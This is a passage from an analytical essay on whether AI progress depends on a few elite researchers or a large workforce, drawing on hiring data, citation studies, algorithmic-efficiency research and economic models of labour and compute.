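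| About 2024 | People who have trained a language model from scratch or can solve its hardest problems | A couple of hundred | OODA Loop |
| 2024 | Researchers able to build a new frontier model | Under 1,000 | The Verge |
| 2025 | Authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | About 523,000 | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | Attendance at 16 AI conferences, online or in person | 101,120 | Stanford HAI |
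| 2026 | People working on foundation models in North America | Over 8,000 | MoClaw |

### From universities to companies

Companies found many of their researchers in universities. In 2013 Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's small company, and several of his students came with him. Facebook hired Yann LeCun from New York University the same year. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reported a sharp rise in the share of authors with a corporate affiliation.

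Money was only part of what attracted Hinton to Google. Peter Norvig, a research director there, told MIT Technology Review that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. A university could not offer that, even if it matched the salary.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, estimated how much deep learning had changed who does AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, including AI conferences, which deep learning transformed after 2012, and conferences on subjects it had hardly affected. They used the second group to estimate how much each type of institution would have published at AI conferences without deep learning. The largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities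 ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute much of this divide to computing power. They also argue that deep learning depends unusually heavily on trained people, because researchers do not fully understand why it works and so cannot write down everything they know. John Carmack's experience seems to suggest otherwise, since he learned most of the important techniques from about forty papers. Both may be right, because someone can learn the techniques from papers and still need years of practice to keep a huge training run from failing.

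Few professors moved to industry. Ahmed and Wahed cite a study that found 180 had left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018, about twelve a year. A professor who moves still does research, and may do more of it with better machines, but usually trains fewer students. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal, and in 2014 he planned to go from training four graduate students to 15. He estimated that there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world, so his students would equal nearly a third of that number. Experts were scarce then largely because few people had taught the subject, and the shortage eased once more people did.

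### The offers of 2025

Companies were already paying large sums for AI researchers in 2014. Google reportedly spent more than $400 million on DeepMind, a London company with no product and, by Bengio's count, about a dozen deep learning experts. That comes to about $33 million per expert, if nothing else in the company had any value. Microsoft's research head compared the cost of a leading expert to that of a top quarterback prospect. A decade later, the candidates Rao was looking for could easily get $1 million a year or more.

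In 2025 Meta went much further. Neuron Makers' *The Talent War* reports that it paid about $14.3 billion for roughly 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Meta also made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Tessl lists other recruits, including four researchers from OpenAI, Ruoming Pang from Apple, and Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company.

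Nobody outside these companies knows exactly what Meta offered. Altman said that some packages were worth $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. But enough staff left that an OpenAI executive compared the experience to a home invasion (The Ringer, 2025). *Week 29, 2025* (2025), a news digest that credits WIRED and The Verge, put the largest offers at $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Ali Ghodsi, the head of Databricks, doubted that anyone was getting offers of $100 million, and told Business Insider that chief executives had an interest in saying their employees had received them. Databricks competes for the same people, so Ghodsi also had an interest in playing down pay.

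TBPN Digest's *Will Brown breaks down Meta's AI talent raid* (2025) argues convincingly that Meta wanted about 20 senior people who had taken a model from its first training run to a product. Meta already had plenty of academic researchers in LeCun's laboratory, but their job was to write important papers rather than build competitive models. If this is right, Meta was mainly paying for skills that people can learn only at a few companies.

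Researchers were soon moving in several directions. By July 2025 OpenAI was hiring from Meta, Tesla and xAI. Pimentel writes that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the paper on LLaMA, Meta's first well-known language model, had left by 2025, and that many of them founded Mistral AI in Paris. Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, raised about $2 billion for her company Thinking Machines, but by January 2026 several researchers were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

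These moves did not have obvious effects on the companies' relative positions. OpenAI lost well-known researchers in 2025 and still kept making strong progress, including the large gain on the ARC tests in September 2026. Meta had caught up before without such offers. Rao said in December 2024 that Meta had started years after OpenAI and Anthropic and had "basically caught up", and that xAI had done so extremely fast. He thought this was possible because models had almost stopped improving. He was wrong about that, but his observation about the newcomers is still useful. It is harder to judge whether the people Meta hired in 2025 helped it catch up again, because Meta was buying enormous amounts of computing power at the same time.

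### Why a researcher could be worth $100 million

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, and one researcher's judgement lets it get the same results for 1% less. She might notice early that a training run is going wrong, or cancel uninformative experiments. She saves the company $100 million a year. At a company that spends $100 million a year, the same 1% would be $1 million. The size of the budget alone can therefore explain a hundredfold difference in what the same researcher is worth.

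The $10 billion is an assumption, but a plausible one. Estimates that Patel put to Sutskever had OpenAI spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

A company should pay a researcher no more than the researcher saves it, and it may have to pay much less. If the next candidate would save 0.9%, or $90 million, the better researcher is worth only $10 million more. If thousands of people could save 1%, they would compete for the job and the salary would fall to roughly what they could earn elsewhere. Very high pay therefore shows that something is scarce, but it could be exceptional ability, experience, or proof that a person can do the job.

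Rao gives a similar example from real life. A programmer who once worked for him moved to OpenAI and wrote code that, according to Rao, runs every time one of its models produces an answer. Rao imagined the company concluding, "This one guy saved us $4 billion". The figure is only Rao's impression, and it should be compared with what the next-best programmer's code would have saved, which might be most of the same money. But the example shows why companies compete for the very best person in a job like this. Once the code exists, the company can run it on every machine it owns, so a tiny improvement is worth a great deal and a second programmer of the same quality adds little.

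But poaching does not add to the supply of talent. If the researcher in the example moves between two companies with equal budgets, her new employer gains $100 million a year and her old employer loses the same amount. A company may still pay for the move to get ahead of its rivals. The field gains only if she is more useful in her new job or brings methods that her new colleagues did not know. The field may even lose for a while, as her old team adjusts to her absence.

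A researcher who changes jobs could well be more useful in the new one. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a security company, said in Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* that laboratories approach hiring like a game of chess, asking whether they have enough rooks and knights. A specialist can be worth far more to a team that lacks her skill than to one that already has three people with it. High pay can also draw new people into the field, though slowly. Gagné thought in 2018 that new university programmes would take at least three to four years to affect the shortage.

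### The case that a few people make the difference

Another explanation for these sums is that a few people determine how fast AI advances. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* argues that by 2025 everyone understood that large computer clusters were not enough, and that companies needed talent to find the next breakthroughs. Sequoia is an investment firm, and investors had by then invested very large sums based on this belief. Neuron Makers reports that Sutskever's company was valued at $32 billion without a product.

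Rao also thinks the best researchers are far better than the rest. He said that finding one is "like looking for LeBron James", and that one researcher's ideas can completely change a product. He expected the number of people who can build and manage the computing systems to grow, but was much less hopeful about the number of top researchers. Mark Zuckerberg took a similar view in a podcast, saying he wanted "a very strong group of a dozen or a couple dozen people", according to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*.

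Companies' spending gives this view some support. Meta could have paid a hundred engineers $1 million each with the money for one $100 million package. It presumably thought that the hundred engineers could not do what the one researcher could. This would be a foolish way to hire if only hours of competent work mattered, as the simplest form of the workforce view implies.

But the hundred engineers might lack only experience. Suppose a researcher has seen a large training run fail and knows why. The engineers could learn the same lesson, but they might have to waste a billion dollars of computing power to do it. In that case $100 million for the researcher is a bargain, even if the researcher isn't a genius. Zuckerberg's small group is also less surprising if, as in the $10 billion example, more people would add little without more machines. He was describing how many researchers one company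 needs, and that company already has thousands of engineers and a lot of hardware.

If experience is what companies lack, people outside the small group of famous researchers should be able to build comparable models with some practice, and there is good evidence that they can. Fortune notes that the young Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models competitive with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without recruiting from the same pool of talent. Either Rao's figure of a couple of hundred left out many people in China, or others learned to do the work fairly quickly.

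Pimentel draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. He says it matched the best American systems in early 2025 with about a tenth of the computing power, and concludes that talent had mattered more than computing power. His example reasonably supports the claim that good researchers can substitute for computing power, but it gives little reason to think they are rare. DeepSeek, a new company in Hangzhou, hired enough of them without competing for the researchers American companies were pursuing so hard.

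Likomanova's *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* describes a group of new companies whose founders often came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and wanted to explore ideas that their former employers were not pursuing. This could spread scarce skills more widely, since researchers who leave the largest laboratories take their experience with them. But the departures from Thinking Machines suggest that even a company with $2 billion finds it hard to keep a team of sought-after researchers together when larger companies want them back.

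## Have AI's advances come from a few people or from many?

Small groups wrote most of the papers behind AI's best-known advances, and two of those advances account for most of the measured improvement in how efficiently language models learn. But nearly all the advances had forerunners, and they relied on chips and data that others had produced. Someone else would probably have reached most of them within a few years. The transformer is the hardest case to judge, because it made the largest difference and no other group published the same design.

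### Do breakthroughs rest on average work?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". The Ortega hypothesis, which sociologists named after this remark, holds that great advances depend on a large body of modest work by average scientists. The opposing Newton hypothesis holds that a small elite does most of the work that matters and builds mainly on the work of earlier elites.

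Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested the idea on physics. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work those papers cited. According to the science blog Nintil, 60% of the citations went to researchers at nine leading departments, which had 21% of all physicists, and 70% went to award winners, who made up 26%. Less important papers also mainly cited elite physicists. Of the articles that the journal *Physical Review* published in 1963, 47% received at most one citation in 1966.

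The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. They accepted that important papers also cite some work by ordinary scientists, but thought that many other people could have done that work. Murray Gell-Mann, a leading theorist of the time, would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. Dixon (1972) was less tentative, telling readers of the *Spectator* in *Shoddy research* that the Coles had "demolished" the idea that everyone contributes, and asking why governments should not curb the number of unproductive scientists.

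One of the Coles later found evidence against reducing the number of scientists. Between 1963 and 1975, American universities hired more new physics professors and then fewer, but the share whose work was later cited hardly changed. If the best people had entered physics regardless of how many jobs there were, that share should have fallen as hiring rose. Of those hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in eleven years, so most of the useful work did come from a minority. But if nobody can identify this minority in advance, a field may have to hire many people to get a few good ones.

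*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) repeated the citation test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. In every field examined, the most-cited papers referred to other highly cited work more often than ordinary papers did, which supports the Newton hypothesis. The difference was large in biology and medicine but much smaller in the physical sciences, a group that included computer science. The most-cited papers also cited a fair amount of middling work, and Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

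Citations also miss a lot of indirect help. If a paper combines the results of ten others, later researchers may cite only that paper. Instruments, software and conversations often leave no citation. Nintil replies that complete records might make the elite look even more important, because researchers also stop citing very famous work once everybody knows it. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to say which is larger. Researchers may also cite papers they have not read. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) found signs of this in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself, where errors had been copied from one paper to another.

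Scientists' output is very uneven. Under Lotka's law, for every hundred authors who publish one paper, about one publishes ten. Of some 15 million people who published scientific work between 1996 and 2011, only 1% published every year, but this group wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Some of them presumably head large laboratories and are named on papers to which many other people contributed.

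### Discoveries made more than once

Even if a small elite makes most of the important discoveries, any particular member may not be necessary. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed to thousands of recorded cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently. He thought discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem.

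Merton went further and claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones that need explaining are those made only once. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an account of Merton's work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his discoveries to himself. Other scientists later made them again without knowing about his work. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton explained discoveries with a single author by saying that the first person to publish had forestalled the others. This is often believable, since scientists usually stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it. But it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any discovery made only once can count as one that somebody else was about to make.

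Merton's conditions may explain why McCarthy's view was more reasonable in 1972 than it is now. AI then had few researchers and weak computers, so no discovery was inevitable in Merton's sense. AI now has hundreds of thousands of researchers and enormous computing power, so it comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

### Seven advances in AI

The table below applies these tests to seven advances. One is long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and learns what to remember. Another is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training makes the system more likely to give the kind they prefer.

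| Advance | Authors of the best-known paper | Earlier or near-simultaneous versions | What had to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation, 1986 | 3 | Seppo Linnainmaa published the basic method in 1970, and Paul Werbos described a version in 1974. Yann LeCun and David Parker had their own by 1985. | Computers that could train small networks with several layers |
| LSTM, 1997 | 2 | Sepp Hochreiter, one of the two authors, had analysed the underlying problem in his 1991 thesis. | Back-propagation. The largest successes also needed faster computers and more data. |
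| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | LeNet had almost the same design in 1989, and other groups were already training networks on GPUs. | GPUs and 1.3 million labelled images |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | Translation systems had used its central mechanism, attention, since 2014. Facebook published a rival design a month earlier. | Chips that do many calculations at once, and large collections of text |
| Learning from human feedback, 2017 | 6, and 20 for the 2022 paper that used it to make language models follow instructions | Smaller systems had learned from people's ratings since the late 2000s. | Reinforcement learning with neural networks, paid raters and, for chatbots, capable language models |
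| Scaling laws for language models, 2020 | 10 | Researchers at Baidu had measured similar regularities in 2017. | Enough computing power to train many models of different sizes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 | Company teams of more than 100 | Researchers had trained models on their own successful reasoning in 2022. DeepSeek released a comparable system four months after OpenAI's o1. | Strong language models, and problems whose answers a computer can check |

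All seven had some kind of forerunner, as Merton would expect, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because forerunners are easy to find in hindsight. A system that used attention in 2014 was not a transformer, and many researchers who knew about attention did not invent one. Back-propagation is a much better example of multiple discovery because several people worked out essentially the same method.

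The number of authors rises from two or three to more than a hundred. Some of this growth reflects the amount of engineering that large models require, but companies may also credit people more generously than universities did in the 1980s. It can be hard to tell from a long list of authors which one or two people had the idea, and a short list leaves out the people who built the computers.

### AlexNet and the scaling laws

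A graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet with only Sutskever and Hinton, which makes it look like the work of a few gifted individuals. But in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) deny that it contained a major intellectual advance. They describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, which LeCun had built 23 years earlier. AlexNet was much larger, with eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters.

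Other people had made this increase possible. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games and film effects, and in 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that the chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. The creators of the ImageNet dataset hired crowd workers online to label more than a million pictures, often for less than the minimum wage, because no university could have afforded the labelling otherwise. This was routine work by many people, much as the Ortega hypothesis describes, and citation counts would not show it.

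To build AlexNet, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton still had to do something their competitors had not done. Neural networks were out of fashion, partly because they were difficult to train and could require many attempts before one worked. The three believed that a much larger network was worth the trouble, and they had the skill to make it run. This took impressive research taste and engineering, but much less than inventing a new theory of intelligence would take.

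The scaling laws look much more like a team result. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. Among other things, they wanted to know how to divide extra computing power between a bigger model and more training text. By their formula, a company with ten times the computing power should make its model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text.

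This advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, so each should roughly triple. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers traced the error to ordinary causes. Kaplan's team had used small models, left some parameters out of the count and kept one training setting fixed when it should have varied.

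Finding and correcting this mistake took careful measurement, many training runs and a second laboratory with enough computing power to check the first one's results, rather than a stroke of genius. This case fits the workforce view well, though only a handful of laboratories could have taken part.

### How much came from a few innovations?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations had made language models more efficient. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a new method needs a tenth of the computing power to match an old one. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but had not established where it came from.

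In the first set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it represents each word's position in the text, and measured how much computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gave a prediction that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Someone who combines the gains claimed in many separate papers will therefore overestimate the field's progress.

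In the second set of experiments, they trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that the rest fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. This difference means that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, a transformer without most of the later refinements improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one.

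Extending these curves to 2023 budgets gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or nearly twelve doublings. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for about eight and a half of them, or 72%, and the Chinchilla rule for nearly two more. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included accounts for less than one and a half.

Thousands of researchers published improvements to the transformer after 2017, but the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested added little to its efficiency. This is some of the best evidence that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. Their paper suggests that future progress may also depend on rare new designs. But a few important ideas could come from many people. The transformer paper had eight authors and the Chinchilla paper had 22, with no authors in common and little overlap between their fields of work.

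The exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to compute budgets tens of thousands of times larger than any they tested. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 times, although the same two advances would still account for most of it. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data and many minor improvements might explain the gap, and if they do, the transformer's share drops to about 59%.

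The comparison may also slightly understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and few people tried to do the same for LSTMs. With as much attention, LSTMs might have done better. In that case, some of the gain that appears to come from one 2017 paper came from the many people who learned how to train transformers.

The gain from better methods also depends on scale. With a small budget, the total gain since 2012 might be only about twentyfold, which is less than the gain from better hardware over a decade. The transformer could not have produced a 352-fold improvement in 2017, because nobody was training models large enough to benefit that much. Companies made the idea more useful by spending more on computers. This also supports Patel's objection to Sutskever, because a brilliant researcher without much computing power might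 discard an idea that helps only at a large scale.

### How benchmarks let the field grow

AI research has relied on a small elite before. Koch and Peterson, drawing on 45 interviews and historical archives, describe how DARPA funded the field in its early decades. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's first computing programmes, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" DARPA gave a few leaders at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions, and 20 or 30 researchers met to help plan what it would support next.

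These leaders could not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure progress. McCarthy said they tended to have "separate empires" and preferred to work alone. Koch and Peterson think this is one of the main reasons the field stagnated. This history counts against trying to solve AI by finding the best people and leaving them alone, although the computers of the time were probably too weak for any of the groups to succeed.

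In the mid-1980s Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a competition in which every team would run its program on the same unseen data. The most accurate would win the funding, and all the teams had to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program for recognising speech narrowly beat one built on rules. The next year five more teams entered and the statistical approach won easily, which settled a debate between the two approaches that had gone on for years.

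Competitions of this kind, now called benchmarks, made it much easier for new people to contribute. A student could download the data, start from the best published method and try to improve the score, without joining one of the rival schools or having a theory of the mind. If she succeeded, everyone could see it at once, instead of waiting years for other scientists to decide whether her idea was important. This is probably one reason AI could grow so quickly without falling into confusion.

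The drawback was that people explored less. When a higher score is the surest way to publish a paper, the safest choice is to make a small change to the method that already scores best. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They found that work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while research on the main alternatives stayed about level. Sutskever was describing a later stage of the same problem when he complained that there were more companies than ideas.

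Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", which is slightly too strong for their own data, because the other approaches lost few researchers but didn't attract the newcomers. The number of researchers in the field therefore grew greatly between 2012 and 2018, while the number of separate attempts at the problem grew much less. Counting papers by keyword also misses the wide range of designs within deep learning.

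They also recognise that AI made its fastest progress after its researchers gave up much of their freedom to choose problems and worked on tasks that the armed forces and companies cared about. Anyone who argues that human-level AI needs more independent thinkers has to explain why researchers achieved so little when they had the most independence.

### How much later would the advances have come?

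The first person to publish usually gets the credit, even if someone else was only a month behind. To find out whether the field needed that person, we would have to know how long everyone else would have taken to make the same advance. We can only guess, though some guesses are much safer than others.

Back-propagation would have arrived at about the same time without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, since LeCun and Parker already had versions of it. Their 1986 paper added a convincing demonstration. Linnainmaa had published the method sixteen years earlier with almost no effect on AI, so the field had lacked people who saw what it was good for. The scaling laws did not depend much on Kaplan's team either, because researchers at Baidu had found similar curves three years earlier.

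AlexNet probably saved a year or two at most, because GPUs were getting faster, the images were available to everyone, and neural networks were already doing well on other tasks. DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model, but OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so this is weaker evidence of how soon DeepSeek would have had the idea by itself.

Figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the field would have been roughly four years behind if nobody had found the transformer or anything as good. Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and at that rate they take a little over four years to grow 352 times. An LSTM trained on a typical 2023 budget would therefore have performed about as well as an early transformer trained on a 2019 budget.

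The real delay could have been longer, because an LSTM reads words in order, which makes it hard to train on thousands of chips at once. Investors might also have spent less on a technology that was improving more slowly. But someone would probably have found a good alternative within six years. Facebook's rival design also used attention and handled many words at once. If the transformer had been invented in 2019, companies could have switched to it immediately and recovered most of the lost progress.

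A few people may have made more difference by continuing to study neural networks after most of the field had lost interest. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and a few others worked on them through the 1990s and 2000s, when rival methods were easier to train and had better mathematical guarantees. Google and Facebook could hire experienced people in 2013 because this group had kept teaching students. If these researchers had all moved to more fashionable subjects, GPUs and large datasets would still have appeared, and someone would surely have tried neural networks with them. But that person would have had to relearn much of how to make the networks work, which could well have taken longer than reinventing AlexNet.

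## Would more researchers speed up progress if computing power stayed the same?

A company that doubled its research staff without buying more chips would probably make faster progress, but much less than twice as fast. Some of the new people would repeat others' work, and all would share the same machines. Economists have formulas for both effects but little data from AI companies. The most direct attempt to measure whether researchers can replace computing power gave opposite answers, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Better researchers are more likely to help than extra ones, because people with good judgement learn more from each experiment.

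### What a larger workforce adds

Economists often assume that the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is research labour (the total thinking work that goes into research) and λ (lambda) describes the returns to research effort. Ten times the labour gives ten times the speed at λ = 1, 5.6 times at λ = 0.75, and 3.2 times at λ = 0.5. Doubling a field's speed therefore takes about 2.5 times as many people at λ = 0.75 and four times as many at λ = 0.5.

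*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. Nobody has measured λ well for AI, and the survey in which researchers guessed the effect of halving their field's effort is a poor substitute. λ may also change with the size of the field, because the hundred-thousandth person to join has more trouble than the tenth in finding something that nobody else is doing.

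### Do ideas get harder to find?

Progress can also slow down because researchers have already had the easy ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) looks for this effect in chips, farming, medicine and the whole economy. It defines research productivity as the rate of growth divided by the effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives Moore's law as its clearest example. Chip density grew steadily at about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but keeping up that rate eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. For crop yields, research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Across the whole American economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold.

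Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues chose an odd standard by treating every doubling as equal progress. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling was a far larger step than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For AI, though, their standard is sensible, because a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result is worth as much as doubling the budget, however many such improvements came before it.

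Hiring more researchers could still speed up progress despite these figures. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ and also depends on how far the field has already got. A large field then meets the same difficulties at the same points as a small one, but gets through them faster. If a fixed workforce would take 30 years to reach a milestone, one ten times larger would take about nine and a half years at λ = 0.5, or a little over five at λ = 0.75. This is true however steeply the difficulty rises along the way.

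Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so a dollar spent on a machine counts the same as a dollar spent on a salary. Their findings are compatible with the workforce view, but they cannot show what extra people would achieve with the same equipment.

### Do large fields slow down?

More worryingly, the size of a field may make new ideas less likely to succeed. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the data.

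Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why a field's size might slow its progress. Readers and reviewers with too many papers to read judge each new one by how it relates to work they already know, so authors learn to stay close to famous papers. New ideas also compete for attention. Chu and Evans compare this to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, a single one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads.

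The citation data fit this account. In a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the ranking changes less. Chu and Evans also counted a paper as disruptive if later authors who cite it mostly don't cite the older work it refers to. They estimate that 49% of papers are disruptive when a subject publishes 1,000 a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

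Larger fields still publish more disruptive papers, even though the percentage is lower. These figures imply about 490 disruptive papers a year in the smallest of these fields, 2,700 in the middle one and 13,000 in the largest. The largest field has ten times as many papers as the middle one and almost five times as many disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The number of papers in the top 5% on this measure grows much more slowly, from about 88 in the smallest field to 360 in the middle one and 600 in the largest. The last tenfold increase in papers therefore yields only 1.7 times as many of these, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2.

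If this finding applied directly to AI research, a larger field would still produce more major new ideas each year, but hiring would be an expensive way to get them. It probably applies less directly, because the study measured a field's size by its papers rather than its researchers, and a method can be very useful without changing what people cite. Chu and Evans found that size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time, but they acknowledge they cannot rule out other causes.

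AI is also partly protected from the problem they describe. A blog post about their study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the hypothesis "very plausible" but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. Benchmarks make such checks easy, but they don't help ideas that need years of development before they can compete, which are the ideas the breakthrough view is about.

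### Hardware as the driver, labour as the stronger input

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, are more optimistic about hiring. In their model, the output of AI research is proportional to K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is the available computing power and L is labour. Ten times as many people with the same computing power would therefore produce about 6.3 times as much, while ten times the computing power with the same people would produce only about 1.6 times as much.

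Yet Douglas and Verstyuk also consider better hardware the main driver of progress in AI. An input's contribution depends on how fast it grows as well as on its elasticity. Computing power doubled about every two years, so it grew 32-fold in a decade. With an elasticity of 0.2, that growth alone could double the output of AI research every ten years (32^0.2 = 2), about as fast as the number of AI papers and patents grew. The workforce would have had to grow 2.4-fold every decade to have the same effect. Computing power contributed more because it grew so much faster, even though a given percentage increase in people would have helped four times as much.

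This explains well how both claims can be true, but the figure of 0.8 is weak evidence about AI. Douglas and Verstyuk took it from the share of income that the American scientific research industry spent on staff in 2017, which was about 80%, and not from observing what happened when AI laboratories hired more people. In a competitive market, a company should pay for each input in proportion to what it contributes, so the method is reasonable for the industry as a whole. But most of that industry does not train neural networks, and a company that spends billions of dollars on chips will divide its spending very differently.

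Douglas and Verstyuk's result also depends on their choice to measure output in papers, since the number of papers naturally rises with the number of people writing them. Scores on AI benchmarks improved much faster than papers accumulated, and the index they built from thousands of benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. They think this may be because AI received a growing share of all computing power. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If they are right, their model understates how much computing power contributed to recent progress.

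Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated similar elasticities from AI research itself. They collected computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 that were tested on recognising or locating objects in pictures, and recorded how much each one improved on the models it was meant to beat. They then compared this improvement with the computing power used and with the researchers' "human capital". They measured human capital by training a neural network to combine the researchers' earlier publications, citations, grants and institutions into the single number that best predicted how successful a team's paper would be.

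Across both tasks, the elasticity was about 0.15 to 0.18 for computing power and 0.28 to 0.30 for human capital. A given percentage increase in human capital therefore again mattered more than the same increase in computing power. But ten times the human capital would only about double the rate of progress, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk's model predicts a 6.3-fold increase from ten times the labour.

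The two results are not strictly comparable. Besiroglu and colleagues studied the teams behind individual papers, so their estimate shows how much a stronger team gets out of one project, while a larger field can also run more projects. Human capital also has no natural unit, so it is hard to picture ten times as much of it. And because their measure predicts citations, it may partly reflect fame. Still, their estimate is especially useful here because it comes from deep learning. It implies that a company doing deep learning research should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing power, a much larger share than most scientific fields spend on equipment.

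### Can researchers replace computing power?

Models with fixed exponents assume that extra labour never stops paying. Its returns diminish, but a company can get any amount of progress from one computer if it hires enough people. That can't be right, since somebody eventually has to run the experiments. Economists allow for this with a more general formula:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

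Y is the amount of effective research, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing power relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), the kind of model that Douglas and Verstyuk use.

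Suppose that computing power (K) and labour (L) have equal weight and both start at 1, and that labour then grows tenfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and Y is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Adding more researchers would shrink the second term in the brackets towards zero, so Y could approach 2 but never exceed it. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and Y is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, and it would keep rising without limit as labour grew. The table gives the results for other increases in labour.

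| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
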